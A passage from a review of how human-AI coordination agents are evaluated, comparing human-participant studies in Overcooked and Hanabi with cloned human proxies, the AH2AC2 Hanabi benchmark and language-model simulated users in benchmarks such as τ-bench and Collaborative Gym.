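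Bonuses give people a reason to try, but how strong a reason depends on how the bonus is awarded. Strouse and colleagues paid ten cents per soup on top of a fixed $4. The average bonus was $6.74, so most of the pay depended on performance. In 2021, Siu and colleagues gave an extra $50 to the highest scorer, which gives little incentive to people who don't expect to win. Li and colleagues offered five yuan in each kitchen to students who reached a target with either partner. A student who reached it with the first partner then had no financial reason to try with the second. Because the order of the partners was random, this shouldn't favour either agent, but it could hide a real difference between them.

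Some people agree with almost any statement on a questionnaire, so the 2021 Hanabi questionnaire included both positive statements ("The agent and I have good teamwork") and negative ones ("I do not trust the agent"), in shuffled order. Asking participants after every game avoids relying on their memory, but answering so often can become tedious.

The wording also varies between studies, which makes ratings hard to compare. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops standard scales to address this, using data from 409 participants in three studies. In one of them, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with each of two bots and two with another person. The human partner provides a reference point, because an agent's 3 out of 5 for adaptivity is easier to interpret if we know whether people would have given a stranger 3 or 5.

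Researchers also have to decide whose answers to exclude. Li and colleagues started with 148 students and removed 18 whose questionnaires were incomplete or had problems such as all zeros. The scale ran from 1 to 7, so a row of zeros probably means the student didn't answer. But a student who hated both partners might also refuse to give them any stars, and excluding such students would make the agents look more popular. To avoid this, researchers should choose the exclusion rule before they see the results. The four people missing from the 2025 Hanabi analysis are less worrying, because a server fault lost their scores.

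An online participant may also use AI to do the study, or be an AI agent operating a browser. A high approval rate doesn't rule this out, since it means only that earlier researchers accepted work from that account. A language model can easily write comments about a partner or fill in a rating scale. Playing Overcooked is harder to delegate because the player has to act several times a second, but someone could play the game and leave the questionnaire to a chatbot. This is a problem because the case for real participants is strongest for the questionnaire.

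If a chatbot's ratings had nothing to do with the partner, they would add noise and make real differences harder to find. If it tended to be polite, every agent would look more popular than it was. A study full of such participants would in effect be using unlabelled human proxies. To guard against this, researchers can ask about specific events in the game, check whether key presses look human, or supervise people directly. The 2021 Hanabi sessions took place over video calls, which makes cheating harder but takes more of the researchers' time.

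### Seventy-three people with six partners

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, an Overcooked study, combines many of these choices. The researchers designed an agent called CECP to work with unfamiliar people in unfamiliar kitchens. They first trained several agents by self-play in many different computer-generated kitchens, saving copies at early, middle and late stages. They then trained CECP to cooperate with all of these fixed copies. CECP also learned to predict what the kitchen would look like after the next step, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

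The researchers recruited 73 people through Prolific, aged 19 to 72 (median 28.5), and paid them $11 each. The median session took 34 minutes. After a tutorial round, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two kitchens. Coordination Ring is a tight loop where players easily block each other, and Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter that players can pass ingredients across.

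Each person played six episodes in random order, one with CECP and one with each of five rivals. The study compared agents within subjects and kitchens between subjects. For each method, the software picked one of eight agents trained from different random starts, so that one lucky or unlucky training run wouldn't decide the result.

After each episode, participants rated the agent on seven things, including whether it was consistent, seemed human-like and was enjoyable to play with. Participants scored significantly more points with CECP than with any of the other five agents. They also rated it higher for adapting to them, and lower for frustrating them and getting in their way.

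CECP's scores are impressive because it had never trained in either test kitchen, while four of its five rivals had. The fifth, CEC, had also trained only in other kitchens, but by self-play, without varied partners. CECP's lead over CEC therefore suggests that varied partners help even when an agent has already seen varied kitchens, although CECP's additional prediction task may also explain some of the lead.

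The researchers compared scores with Welch's t-test, which assumes that the scores for two agents come from different people. The same people played with both, so the test discards information. If people's scores with two agents have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference. The test therefore probably understates the evidence for CECP. The ratings call for more caution because seven statements and five rivals give 35 comparisons. If no real differences existed, one or two would still fall below p = 0.05 by chance on average. The researchers mention no correction for this, whereas Siu and colleagues applied one to their final questionnaire in 2021.

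The paper also describes no bonus, exclusions or checks for AI use. Any participants who put in little effort would probably have reduced the measured differences between agents, so carelessness is unlikely to explain CECP's lead.

A bigger limitation is that each person spent only 200 steps with each agent, which is 40 seconds at the speed Strouse and colleagues used. People can tell in that time whether a partner keeps bumping into them, but 40 seconds isn't long for judging whether the partner has adapted. A participant might call an agent adaptive just because it stayed out of the way.

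Evidence besides the survey also supports the claim that CECP adapts. With simulated partners, it changed its behavior according to how well trained they were. For example, it would finish a nearly full pot itself when the partner was a beginner, but start on the closer pot when the partner was likely to help. The researchers also used CECP's internal activity to estimate how skilled its human partners were, and the estimates loosely matched the experience people had reported beforehand. This is some evidence that what CECP learned from simulated partners applies to people too.

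### Ratings, paired preferences and longer acquaintance

Three other Overcooked studies made different trade-offs between the number of people, the number of partners and the time spent with each.

| Study | People analysed | Games per person | Kinds of partner per person | Games with each kind | How people gave opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* | 73 | 6 | 6 | 1 | Ratings after every game |
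| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 20 | 5 | About 4, in different kitchens | Preference after every two games |
| Li and colleagues | 130 | 10 | 2 | 5, one per kitchen | Ratings after every game, comparison at the end |
| Wang and colleagues | 36 | 32 | 4 | 8 in a row | Ratings after every eight games, choice of best partner |

Strouse and colleagues asked people which of their last two partners they preferred, and how strongly. Direct comparison avoids a problem with separate ratings, where one person's 4 may be another person's 2. Both games took place in the same kitchen, which keeps people from blaming one partner for a harder kitchen. But a preference doesn't show whether either partner was any good.

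The researchers' own agent had trained with 32 self-play agents at three levels of skill. People delivered more soups with it than with any of the rival agents (p < 0.001), and preferred it to all of them. But preferences alone would have given only a borderline result against the agent trained with a behavioural clone (p = 0.047).

The COLE study had the most people, but each student played with COLE and only one of four rivals, so each comparison involved about 32 students. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference, students' average preference for COLE was 0.88 against a self-play agent and 0.68 against MEP, the strongest rival. Students played five games with each partner, which gave them a better basis for judgement than one game would. However, the design is less useful for ranking the rivals, since no student played with two of them.

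In Coordination Ring, MEP did slightly better than COLE in points and ratings. Li and colleagues found that MEP always went round anticlockwise, so students could easily fit in with it. They argue that this misled students into overestimating MEP's contribution and how well they understood it. That seems a little unfair to the students, who were asked whether they understood the agent's intentions and probably did, since it always went the same way. But the example shows that an agent that doesn't adapt at all can get good teamwork ratings because the person adapts to it.

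Wang and colleagues needed participants to play repeated games with the same agent because theirs, CooT, chooses its moves using a record of its last five games with a partner. In a single game, it would have had no record to use. Participants averaged 63.5 points with CooT, compared with 53.0 with MEP, the next best agent. They also wrote comments after each block of eight games, and nine of these mentioned CooT adapting to them, more than for any other agent. This design limited everyone to one kitchen, so the study gives little evidence of how CooT would do with people in other kitchens.

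Whether 36 people are enough depends on the size of the difference being measured. Half of them chose CooT as the best of the four partners. If they had chosen at random, 18 or more would have picked it only about one time in a thousand. But CooT's average rating for adaptivity was 3.1 and MEP's was 2.9, and with 36 people a gap that small could easily be due to chance. More games with the same people would give a better estimate of how those individuals play, but not of how much people differ from one another.

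### What human studies cost

Participants often cost less than one might expect. Strouse and colleagues paid 114 people an average of $10.74 each, or roughly $1,200 for 2,280 games, about 54 cents a game. In 2021, Siu and colleagues spent $350 in all. The researchers' time is probably the greater expense. The 29 Hanabi sessions took 44 to 73 hours in total, not counting ethical review, recruitment and building the interface. Li and colleagues have published their experimental platform, which should save other laboratories some of this work.

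Human studies are also hard to repeat exactly, because participants can't unlearn the game. A failure to get the same result can still be informative. The second Hanabi experiment found the same weak link between score and popularity as the first, but not the same clear preference for SmartBot. If the researchers could have reset and retested the original 29 people, they would presumably have found that preference again, and might have assumed it held for people in general.

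Using real participants becomes impractical when an agent needs partners to learn from. Strouse and colleagues trained each of their agents for a billion steps. At five steps per second, a person would have to play for more than six years without a break to complete that many.

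## The case for proxies trained on records of human play

Training an agent can take a billion steps of Overcooked, which is more than people will play. A program trained on move-by-move records of people's online games can partner the agent for as long as needed. Supporters also want to use these proxies for testing. At the pace of the 2021 Hanabi sessions, people would need at least 250 hours to play 1,000 games. A program can play them at almost no cost, and every laboratory can use the same program.

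Human studies can also be too noisy to be informative. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) first tried testing their Overcooked agents with people in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, but behaviour varied so much that they would have needed huge samples. With a program as the partner, researchers can run enough games to average out the noise.

All of this depends on the program playing roughly as people do. Games are a good place to try building such a program, since a computer can log each move and the situation in which the player made it.

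### Learning to press the key a person pressed

Most Overcooked research builds on *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). Carroll and colleagues built the simplified version of the game that other laboratories still use, in which a soup made from three onions earns 20 points. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The researchers recorded pairs of people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and kept 12 to 17 games for each of five kitchens. A game lasted about 1,200 steps.

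Behavioural cloning treats each recorded situation as a question and the key the person pressed as the answer. The clone assigns a probability to each of the six actions, and training adjusts it to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action the person took, N is the number of recorded steps, and θ stands for the clone's adjustable numbers. If the person moved left and the clone gave "left" a probability of 0.9, the step adds about 0.11 to the sum. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. If people in a certain spot go left 70% of the time and right 30%, the clone minimises its loss by giving those same probabilities.

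A dozen or so games is very little data for a neural network, so Carroll and colleagues used 64 hand-picked numbers as the clone's input for each situation, such as the distances to the partner, the nearest onion and the nearest pot. They also threw out games in which a pair earned less than roughly what one person could have earned alone. That is sensible if the aim is a competent partner, but it means the clone imitates only pairs who worked together fairly well.

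### How a small mistake grows

A clone learns only from situations that people got into. If it makes a move that no person would have made, it may reach a situation the records don't cover, where its next move is little better than a guess and can take it even further from the recorded situations.

Suppose a clone makes such a mistake once in every 1,000 steps and never returns to familiar situations. In a 400-step game, it has about a one in three chance of getting lost, and it spends an average of about 70 steps lost. If each mistake affected only one step, the average would be 0.4 steps. Real clones sometimes recover, so 70 is pessimistic, but a clone can predict recorded moves very well and still play badly.

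Carroll and colleagues found that their clones sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other. Two people who block each other in a corridor usually find a way past, so the records probably contain few long stand-offs to learn from. The researchers added a rule that makes a clone act at random after three steps in the same position. They saw no unwanted effects, but this part of the proxy's behaviour was programmed rather than learned from the players.

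More records of the same kind would not remove the problem entirely, because they show people playing with people, while the proxy has to play with an AI agent. An agent with strange habits will lead the clone into unfamiliar situations, and these are the agents that most need testing. Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically recording people with the current agent and retraining the clone. This would help, but it brings back some of the expense that the proxy was supposed to save.

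### Training with one clone and testing with another

Carroll and colleagues divided the recorded games at random into two groups and trained a clone on each. One clone served as a practice partner for a new agent, and the other served only as the test proxy. If one clone had done both, the agent could have scored well by exploiting that clone's peculiarities.

The new agent is called a best response to the clone. In the notation used earlier, it is trained to find the policy π that maximises J(π, π_BC), where π_BC is the clone. The clone does not change during training, so the agent can treat it as part of the kitchen. In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start let it do all the work. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone.

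With the test proxy, the best response clearly outscored agents trained by self-play or in a small population of learning agents. Those agents did very well with their training partners but struggled to match even a plain clone when paired with the proxy. To see how high a score was possible, the researchers also trained an agent with the test proxy itself. The best response came closer to that agent's score than the other agents did.

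In an experiment with planning programs, though, a planner did well with the test proxy only when it had an exact model of that proxy. When it used the training clone as its model instead, the two players often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. Carroll and colleagues had removed all randomness from these players to keep the computation manageable, so neither would break the deadlock. Still, the two clones came from the same small pool of people, and they differed enough to cause these failures.

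Then 60 people each played all five kitchens with one of the three trained agents. The best-response agent scored highest in three kitchens and was about level with the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01), so the agent that did best with the proxy also did best with people.

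The lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learn an agent's habits and adapt to them. In one kitchen, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver soup, even when somebody was standing in the way, and people learned to move. Adapting in this way helps a rigid agent more than a flexible one, so the difference between them will look too large when they are tested with a proxy that can't adapt. The researchers also attribute the weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to poor clones. In those two kitchens, pairs of clones had scored well below the average person.

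Two details complicate the comparison. After the human study, Carroll and colleagues improved their training settings and updated the simulated results, but did not repeat the study with people. The proxy and the participants therefore played with slightly different agents, which may account for some of the difference in the size of the lead. The researchers also removed 41 human games, many of them because participants were only watching the agent or getting in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. People often try to break a new AI agent, but a clone trained on cooperative pairs never will. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

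Practice with a clone may help because clones are erratic, not because they are human-like. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since the population agent had also trained with varied partners and did no better. But in the later study by Strouse and colleagues, an agent trained with varied partners and no human data did better with people than an agent trained as a best response to a clone. The question is still open, because another study with human participants has since found the opposite.

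### Where the proxy and the people disagree

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of nine agents with 80 people in two kitchens. In both kitchens, the agent trained as the best response to a clone of human players outscored the one trained with Strouse and colleagues' varied-population method. Liang and colleagues' own method, GAMMA, trains a model to generate many different partners, then trains an agent to work with them. One version adjusts the generated partners to resemble people whose play was recorded.

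The GAMMA study used a cloned proxy to compare agents trained without human data, but not to evaluate agents trained with a clone, because of concern that they could exploit the proxy. The results support this concern. In Counter Circuit, the human-adjusted version of GAMMA scored no higher than the best response when the partner was a held-out proxy. With people, it averaged 91.1 points and the best response 53.5, a 70% improvement that testing with the proxy alone would have missed. Training and test clones learn from different games, but they learn in the same way from similar people, so an agent can still exploit weaknesses that both clones share.

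The proxy was a better guide to results with people when the agents had never trained with human data. In tests with the proxy, GAMMA improved three existing methods. In tests with people, GAMMA also raised the average scores of all three methods in both kitchens, although one of the six increases was not statistically significant. A cloned proxy is therefore more believable when the agent under test has not practised with a similar clone.

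*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an agent called GOAT. During GOAT's training, a second program searches for partners that play well with copies of themselves but badly with GOAT. It can choose only from partners generated by a fixed model of cooperative play, so it finds partners that are hard to work with rather than ones that sabotage the game.

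When paired with a proxy cloned from records of human play, GOAT outscored all four rivals trained on simulated partners in both test kitchens. Chaudhary and colleagues then had 40 people each play six rounds, one with each of six agents. In the harder kitchen, where players can make onion or tomato soup, GOAT scored 38% more than the best earlier method. But in the other kitchen, Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from that of GAMMA (p = 0.349) or MEP, an older population method (p = 1.0).

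Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three agents were close to the best possible score in Counter Circuit. The 2024 results make that unlikely, because people averaged 81.1 points there with the same version of GAMMA and 91.1 with the human-adjusted version. The proxy may instead have exaggerated GOAT's lead. Some of the study's other p-values are also suspiciously small, down to about 10⁻¹⁸⁰. Forty people playing one round with each agent could hardly produce such a value unless the test counted something smaller than a round as a separate observation. Counting that way would make differences look more certain than they are, which makes it more striking that the test found none between GOAT and MEP.

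*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a proxy whose settings came from earlier work on human data. Its agent came first in all five test kitchens with the proxy, and in all but the hardest with 20 students. But GOAT's lead disappeared in the easier of its two kitchens, so we can't tell from difficulty alone when to distrust a proxy.

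An average score can also hide rare failures, whoever the partner is. Knott and colleagues tested their agents on particular situations, such as whether an agent takes over when its partner has left the keyboard. Agents passed more of these tests when some training games started from situations in records of human play. Yet their average score with 20 held-out human models, half of them clones, stayed level or fell, so the score alone would have made the change look useless or harmful.

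### Borrowed evidence and small samples

Once a proxy has a good reputation, other laboratories may use it without testing their own agents with people. Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (2024), in *BCR-DRL*, report that their training method increased rewards by about 20% in simulated kitchens. They used clones from Carroll and colleagues, citing that earlier work as evidence that the clones are reliable. In the three Overcooked kitchens they chose, most of the clones had scored about as well as an average person when paired with their own copies. But that doesn't show that a 20% difference between two new agents would remain when the agents play with people.

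Researchers sometimes also use one proxy to judge another. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) presents a new way of imitating people, and partly supports it by showing that its agents earn more than plain clones when paired with a human proxy (151.8 points against 115.8 in one kitchen). This shows that the new agents are better at the cooking task, but it is weaker evidence that they imitate people better, since an expert agent with no human habits might earn even more.

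The standard records are also old. In November 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* still used the games that Carroll and colleagues had collected by 2019. Its test proxies learned from five games per kitchen, or three in Forced Coordination. Each game had two players, so a proxy could represent at most ten people. The paper used 70% of the records for training and 30% for testing, whereas Carroll and colleagues had divided them into two groups, one for each of their two clones, and then picked by hand which trained copies to keep. Laboratories can thus build different proxies from the same records, so proxies in Overcooked only partly fulfil the promise of giving everyone an identical partner.

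### A Hanabi proxy built from 147,621 games

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2) addresses both problems. Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website for playing Hanabi. They trained two proxies for each number of players and kept them on their own server, so that every entrant is tested with the same four proxies.

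They began with behavioural cloning. Their clones take in the whole history of a game, not just the current situation, so they can respond to what a partner has done so far, although their parameters stay fixed. There was thousands of times more data than in Overcooked, but cloning still failed badly. In this version of Hanabi, a team that makes three mistakes scores zero. The two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves. The three-player clones, trained on fewer than half as many games, scored zero in 76% and 66%.

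To make the clones sturdier, Dizdarević and colleagues continued training them by self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human habits. The combined loss is

L = (1 − λ) · L_IPPO + λ · KL(π_BC ‖ π_HP),

where π_BC is the original clone and π_HP is the proxy in training.

L_IPPO is the reinforcement learning part. It pushes the proxy towards moves that led to better scores than expected, and limits how far each update can change the policy. IPPO stands for independent proximal policy optimisation, where "independent" means that each player treats the other players as part of the game while learning. Used alone, L_IPPO would let the proxies invent private conventions, like the agents that settled on lever four.

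The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the proxy's probabilities have moved from the clone's. In each situation it is the sum, over all moves a, of π_BC(a) · log(π_BC(a) / π_HP(a)). Suppose the clone gives a hint with probability 0.7 and discards with probability 0.3. If the proxy keeps those probabilities, the penalty is zero. If it shifts to 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is about 0.15. If it almost stops giving the hint, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, the penalty is about 2.6. The proxy can therefore become more decisive with a fairly small penalty, but the penalty is large if it almost stops doing something people often do.

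The weight λ sets the balance between the score and closeness to the clone, from 0 (only the score counts) to 1 (only closeness counts). The two are on different scales, so a λ of 0.2 doesn't make a proxy "20% human". Dizdarević and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.3 and trained each proxy for five billion steps.

| Players | λ | Zero-score games, clone | Zero-score games, proxy | Proxy's average score | Human moves predicted |
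|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 11.42% | 0.10% | 22.55 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 17.70% | 0.04% | 22.97 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 75.82% | 0.34% | 20.88 | 43% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 66.02% | 0.20% | 21.21 | 44% |

The scores in the table come from games between copies of the same player. People in the records averaged 23.09 points in two-player games and 22.94 in three-player games, so the three-player proxies score about two points lower than the people they imitate.

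### Did the stronger proxies become less human?

The extra training made the proxies slightly worse at predicting human moves. On games held back from training, average accuracy fell from 67% to 63% with two players and from 51% to 44% with three. But the clone that predicts single moves best does not necessarily play the most human game. The lowest score in the human records is 1, perhaps because the collection leaves out games in which a team lost all its lives. A three-player clone that scores zero most of the time is not playing like these people, however well it predicts their moves in situations they reached. The extra training probably made whole games more human by cutting out these zero scores, even though individual moves became slightly less human.

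The proxy's 63% accuracy is better than it sounds, because several moves may be reasonable in the same position. The person's actual move was among the proxy's two top-ranked moves 82% of the time and among its top four 95% of the time. Knowing how often one experienced player can predict another's move would make the 63% easier to judge. If that figure were 65%, the proxy would be almost as accurate as an experienced player, but if it were 90%, the proxy would fall well short.

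Dizdarević and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty weight λ by training eight more two-player agents from one new clone. With λ at 0, the agent never scored zero in 5,000 games with a copy of itself, but it predicted human moves with only 33% accuracy and cooperated badly with the clone. At 0.2, accuracy was 63%, again with no zero scores. At 0.7, accuracy was 67%, almost the same as the clone's, but 113 games ended in zero. A moderate penalty evidently achieves most of the resemblance to human play while avoiding most of the zero scores.

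Dizdarević and colleagues also paired finished proxies with clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies, so the proxies had kept conventions that the clone could work with. In the human records of two-player games, players gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could, compared with 45% and 48% for the proxies. The researchers also went through a proxy game move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed the players' conventions. In three of the eight failures, the proxy had received a hint to play its blue 3 but did something else. The researchers describe most of the mistakes as human-like, though a human partner might not have described this repeated mistake that way.

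### Why entrants get only 1,000 games

Dizdarević and colleagues published only 3,079 human games and kept the rest private, along with the proxies, so that entrants could not train agents directly with the proxies. An agent trained that way might score very well by learning the habits of four programs, and the leaderboard would then be weak evidence of how well agents play with people.

An entrant registers the experiment in advance and gets a key for one evaluation, which consists of 1,000 games for each number of players. The agent and the proxy exchange moves through an online interface that also hides the agent's own cards from it. A two-player game lasts about 65 turns, so 1,000 games give the entrant about 65,000 turns. That is far too few to train an agent in the usual way, since each proxy took five billion steps to train, but it is enough to estimate the average score precisely.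 If scores have a standard deviation of about five points, the average of 1,000 games has a standard error of about 0.16.

That precision applies only to these proxies. Playing 1,000 games with two programs is like testing an agent over many games with two people who learned Hanabi from the same group of players. The games show very accurately how well the agent works with those two partners, but they provide much less evidence about how it would work with anyone else.

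The first two-player results were as follows. The last column gives the cross-entropy loss on human moves, so a lower number means better prediction.

| Method | Average score with proxies | Loss on human moves |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (OBL) | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone (BR-BC) | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Varied population of self-play agents | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 7.81 |
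| Clone with regularised self-play | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone (BC) | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The winner, OBL, uses no human data. It trains agents to act on what the cards and hints reveal, without relying on arbitrary conventions. The plain clone predicted human moves best but came last, so predicting what people do is evidently a different skill from being a good partner for them. It came last because entrants had only a small set of human games to learn from, and their clones collapsed even more often than the full-size ones.

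Dizdarević and colleagues also trained a best response to a clone that had learned from the entire collection. This agent averaged 22.59, about three points more than the version limited to the public games. Some of the gain must come from better knowledge of how people play. But the proxies were built from clones trained on the same collection, and the Overcooked results show that this kind of overlap can easily inflate an agent's score.

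### Nobody has yet tried the Hanabi proxies on people

All the checks so far compare the proxies with human records or with clones made from those records. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the "ultimate validation" requires people to play with the proxies, which they leave to future work. A proxy could match the recorded rate of hints and still respond oddly when a partner does something that never happened on hanab.live, as AI agents are likely to do.

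The records also come from one community, and all the games follow the H-Group conventions, a written set of strategies for interpreting hints and choosing discards. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that the conventions include many techniques, which players mix according to their strength, so the records contain more variety than a single strategy would. But someone who learned Hanabi casually at home would not know most of these techniques. When the researchers described the conventions to DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, its two-player average score rose from 5.43 to 9.91 over 100 games, so its score depended partly on knowing one community's customs. OBL's success shows that an agent can do well without learning those customs from human records, but it does not show how the agents would rank with beginners.

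Scores from human players provide some indirect evidence. The AH2AC2 proxies averaged 10.16 points with a self-play agent and 13.91 with an other-play agent. The board game club members in the 2020 study by Hu and colleagues averaged 9.15 and 15.75 with bots of the same two general kinds. Both groups scored higher with the other-play agents, and their averages are surprisingly close. However, the bots were different, the club sample was small, and nobody designed the studies for this comparison, so the close match may be partly luck.

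Experts have also played with agents trained much like the proxies. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) collected 111 games with an agent trained to play as well as possible with a clone of human players, and 113 with an agent whose training kept it close to human play. The second agent did slightly better. This suggests that keeping an agent close to human data can make it a good partner for people, but not that the agent is a good substitute for a person. The paper also notes that the choice of human testers has a "profound impact" on the scores.

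A study of about that size could test the AH2AC2 ranking. The 2022 experiment paid experts $0.60 a point, so a perfect game cost $15, and all 224 games cost at most $3,360. If scores again have a standard deviation of about five points, 112 games with each of two agents would give a standard error of about 0.7 points for the difference between their average scores, or somewhat more because the same experts would play repeatedly. That should easily show whether OBL beats the varied-population agent by close to the seven points it does with the proxies. It might also show whether OBL's 1.6-point lead over the best response is real.

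## The case for language models as simulated users

A player in a two-player game of Hanabi has at most 20 possible moves, so a cloned proxy can learn a probability for each. But a customer who wants to return a water bottle can phrase the request in too many ways to list, add a second request halfway through, or volunteer information the agent didn't ask for. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, explain that older simulators mostly chose from a short list of actions, such as whether to click a link. When the simulated user had to write something, designers limited the options, for example by allowing only keywords from a fixed vocabulary. A language model can write the user's messages without choosing from a list.

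Records of real conversations aren't enough on their own, because what users say depends on what the agent did. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who complains that a coding agent has committed a change (saved it to the project's history) too early. That complaint makes no sense to a new agent that hasn't committed anything. Every new agent therefore needs new conversations, which cost much less with simulated users. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a customer-service conversation cost about 15 cents, counting both the agent and the simulated user, and a full run of 279 tasks cost about $40. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), human participants each received nearly $10 for completing two shopping tasks and the accompanying surveys.

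Researchers can also rerun a simulated user with one thing changed, such as the user's patience or the agent's instructions, whereas a person who repeats a task remembers what they learned the first time.

### One customer, from request to score

Much of this work follows the procedure in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, with a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the company's database. The models in the original tests are now old, but the procedure is still in use.

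In one retail task, a language model plays Mei Davis, following an instruction that the agent can't see. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

The user model sends the first message. It then receives the agent's messages, but not the agent's tool calls or the database. The agent looks up the customer, the order and the prices. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei can't have both. Returning the bottle would give her $54.04, and the exchanges would save her $41.64. The agent should tell her both amounts, get her agreement, and call the return tool with the right order, item and credit card.

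When the user model has finished, it sends a stop marker that ends the episode. The agent can take at most 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls. A program then checks whether the final database is identical to the one that the correct return would produce, and whether the agent's messages contain both amounts. The reward is

r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the database is right and r_output is 1 if the messages contain the required information. An agent that makes the right return but never mentions $41.64 scores zero.

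This check needs exactly one correct outcome. If the instruction didn't specify how Mei wants to pay or be paid, the user model might choose a credit card in one run and something else in the next, and a competent agent would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues therefore tested each instruction and revised it until they found no ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that almost always failed. This makes the score objective, but it also means that each simulated customer has a definite request, while a real customer in Mei's position might change her mind and keep the bottle.

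Researchers can run the same simulated customer many times, so they can measure how consistently an agent succeeds. Yao and colleagues define pass^k as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If it succeeds in c out of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. An agent that helps Mei in six of eight conversations has a pass^1 of 0.75 and a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 0.54. Averaged over the retail tasks, GPT-4o's pass^1 was above 60% in 2024, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

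### When the user can also act

In τ-bench, only the agent can change the database, but someone who calls technical support usually has to do part of the work. Barres and colleagues therefore gave the simulated user a mock phone with 30 tools, for actions such as reading the status bar or turning off airplane mode. The agent can see the customer's account but not the phone, so it has to ask the user. A task succeeds if the phone ends up in the right state, for example with its service connected.

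To separate technical skill from the ability to guide someone, Barres and colleagues also let agents operate the phone themselves. Having to guide the simulated user instead lowered success by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. The simulated user's errors may explain some of this drop, but probably not most of it, because annotators found errors serious enough to prevent success in only 6% of a sample of 50 phone-support conversations.

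Barres and colleagues found some kind of user error in 16% of the conversations where the simulated user had a phone to check, compared with 40% in the retail tasks and 47% in the airline tasks, where the user can only talk. They attribute the lower rate to the phone, since a user model that can read the status bar doesn't have to make up what it shows.

Some of the simulated customers had personas, such as a patient office administrator of 41 and a retired librarian of 64 who was easily flustered. Agents did better with the administrator. Customers without a persona were about as hard to help as the librarian, or harder, so leaving out the persona doesn't produce an average customer. Each task had only one persona, though, so differences between tasks may partly explain these results. Running every task with every persona would be a better test, and simulation makes such tests easy to run.

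In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), a user and an agent work together on a travel plan, the related-work section of a research paper, or an analysis of data tables. The simulated user knows things the agent doesn't, such as a budget limit. At each step it can answer a question, give feedback, edit the work, wait or finish. Neither side has to wait for its turn. When real participants used the same system, 21–32% of their actions were directly on the work or its tools, so a simulated user that could only chat would leave out a good deal of what people do.

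The table compares GPT-4o working alone with a GPT-4o agent that first decides whether to act, send a message or wait. Scores run from 0 to 1 and cover only finished work. The last column shows how often real participants preferred the result of their collaboration to what the autonomous agent had produced from their initial request.

| Task | Finished alone | Finished with simulated user | Score alone | Score with simulated user | Real participants preferring joint result |
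|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | 87.3% | 73.5% | 0.591 | 0.667 | 86% |
| Related-work section | 96.0% | 97.0% | 0.583 | 0.658 | 66% |
| Data analysis | 99.1% | 89.1% | 0.408 | 0.434 | 74% |

Collaboration improved finished work in all three tasks with simulated users, and the 99 real participants, in 150 sessions, also preferred the joint results in all three. This agreement is encouraging for simulation, but it depends on ignoring unfinished work. When unfinished work counts as zero, the agent alone scores higher on average than the agent with a simulated user in both travel planning (0.52 versus 0.49) and data analysis. Real participants finished every task because, as Shao and colleagues explain, they made sure it got done. The simulation therefore seems to have predicted the quality of finished work correctly but underestimated how often the pair would finish.

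The comparison with people has weaknesses too. Participants judged work they had helped make, which may be partly why they liked it. They also worked with only one of the agents, so the study doesn't show whether simulated users rank agents as people would.

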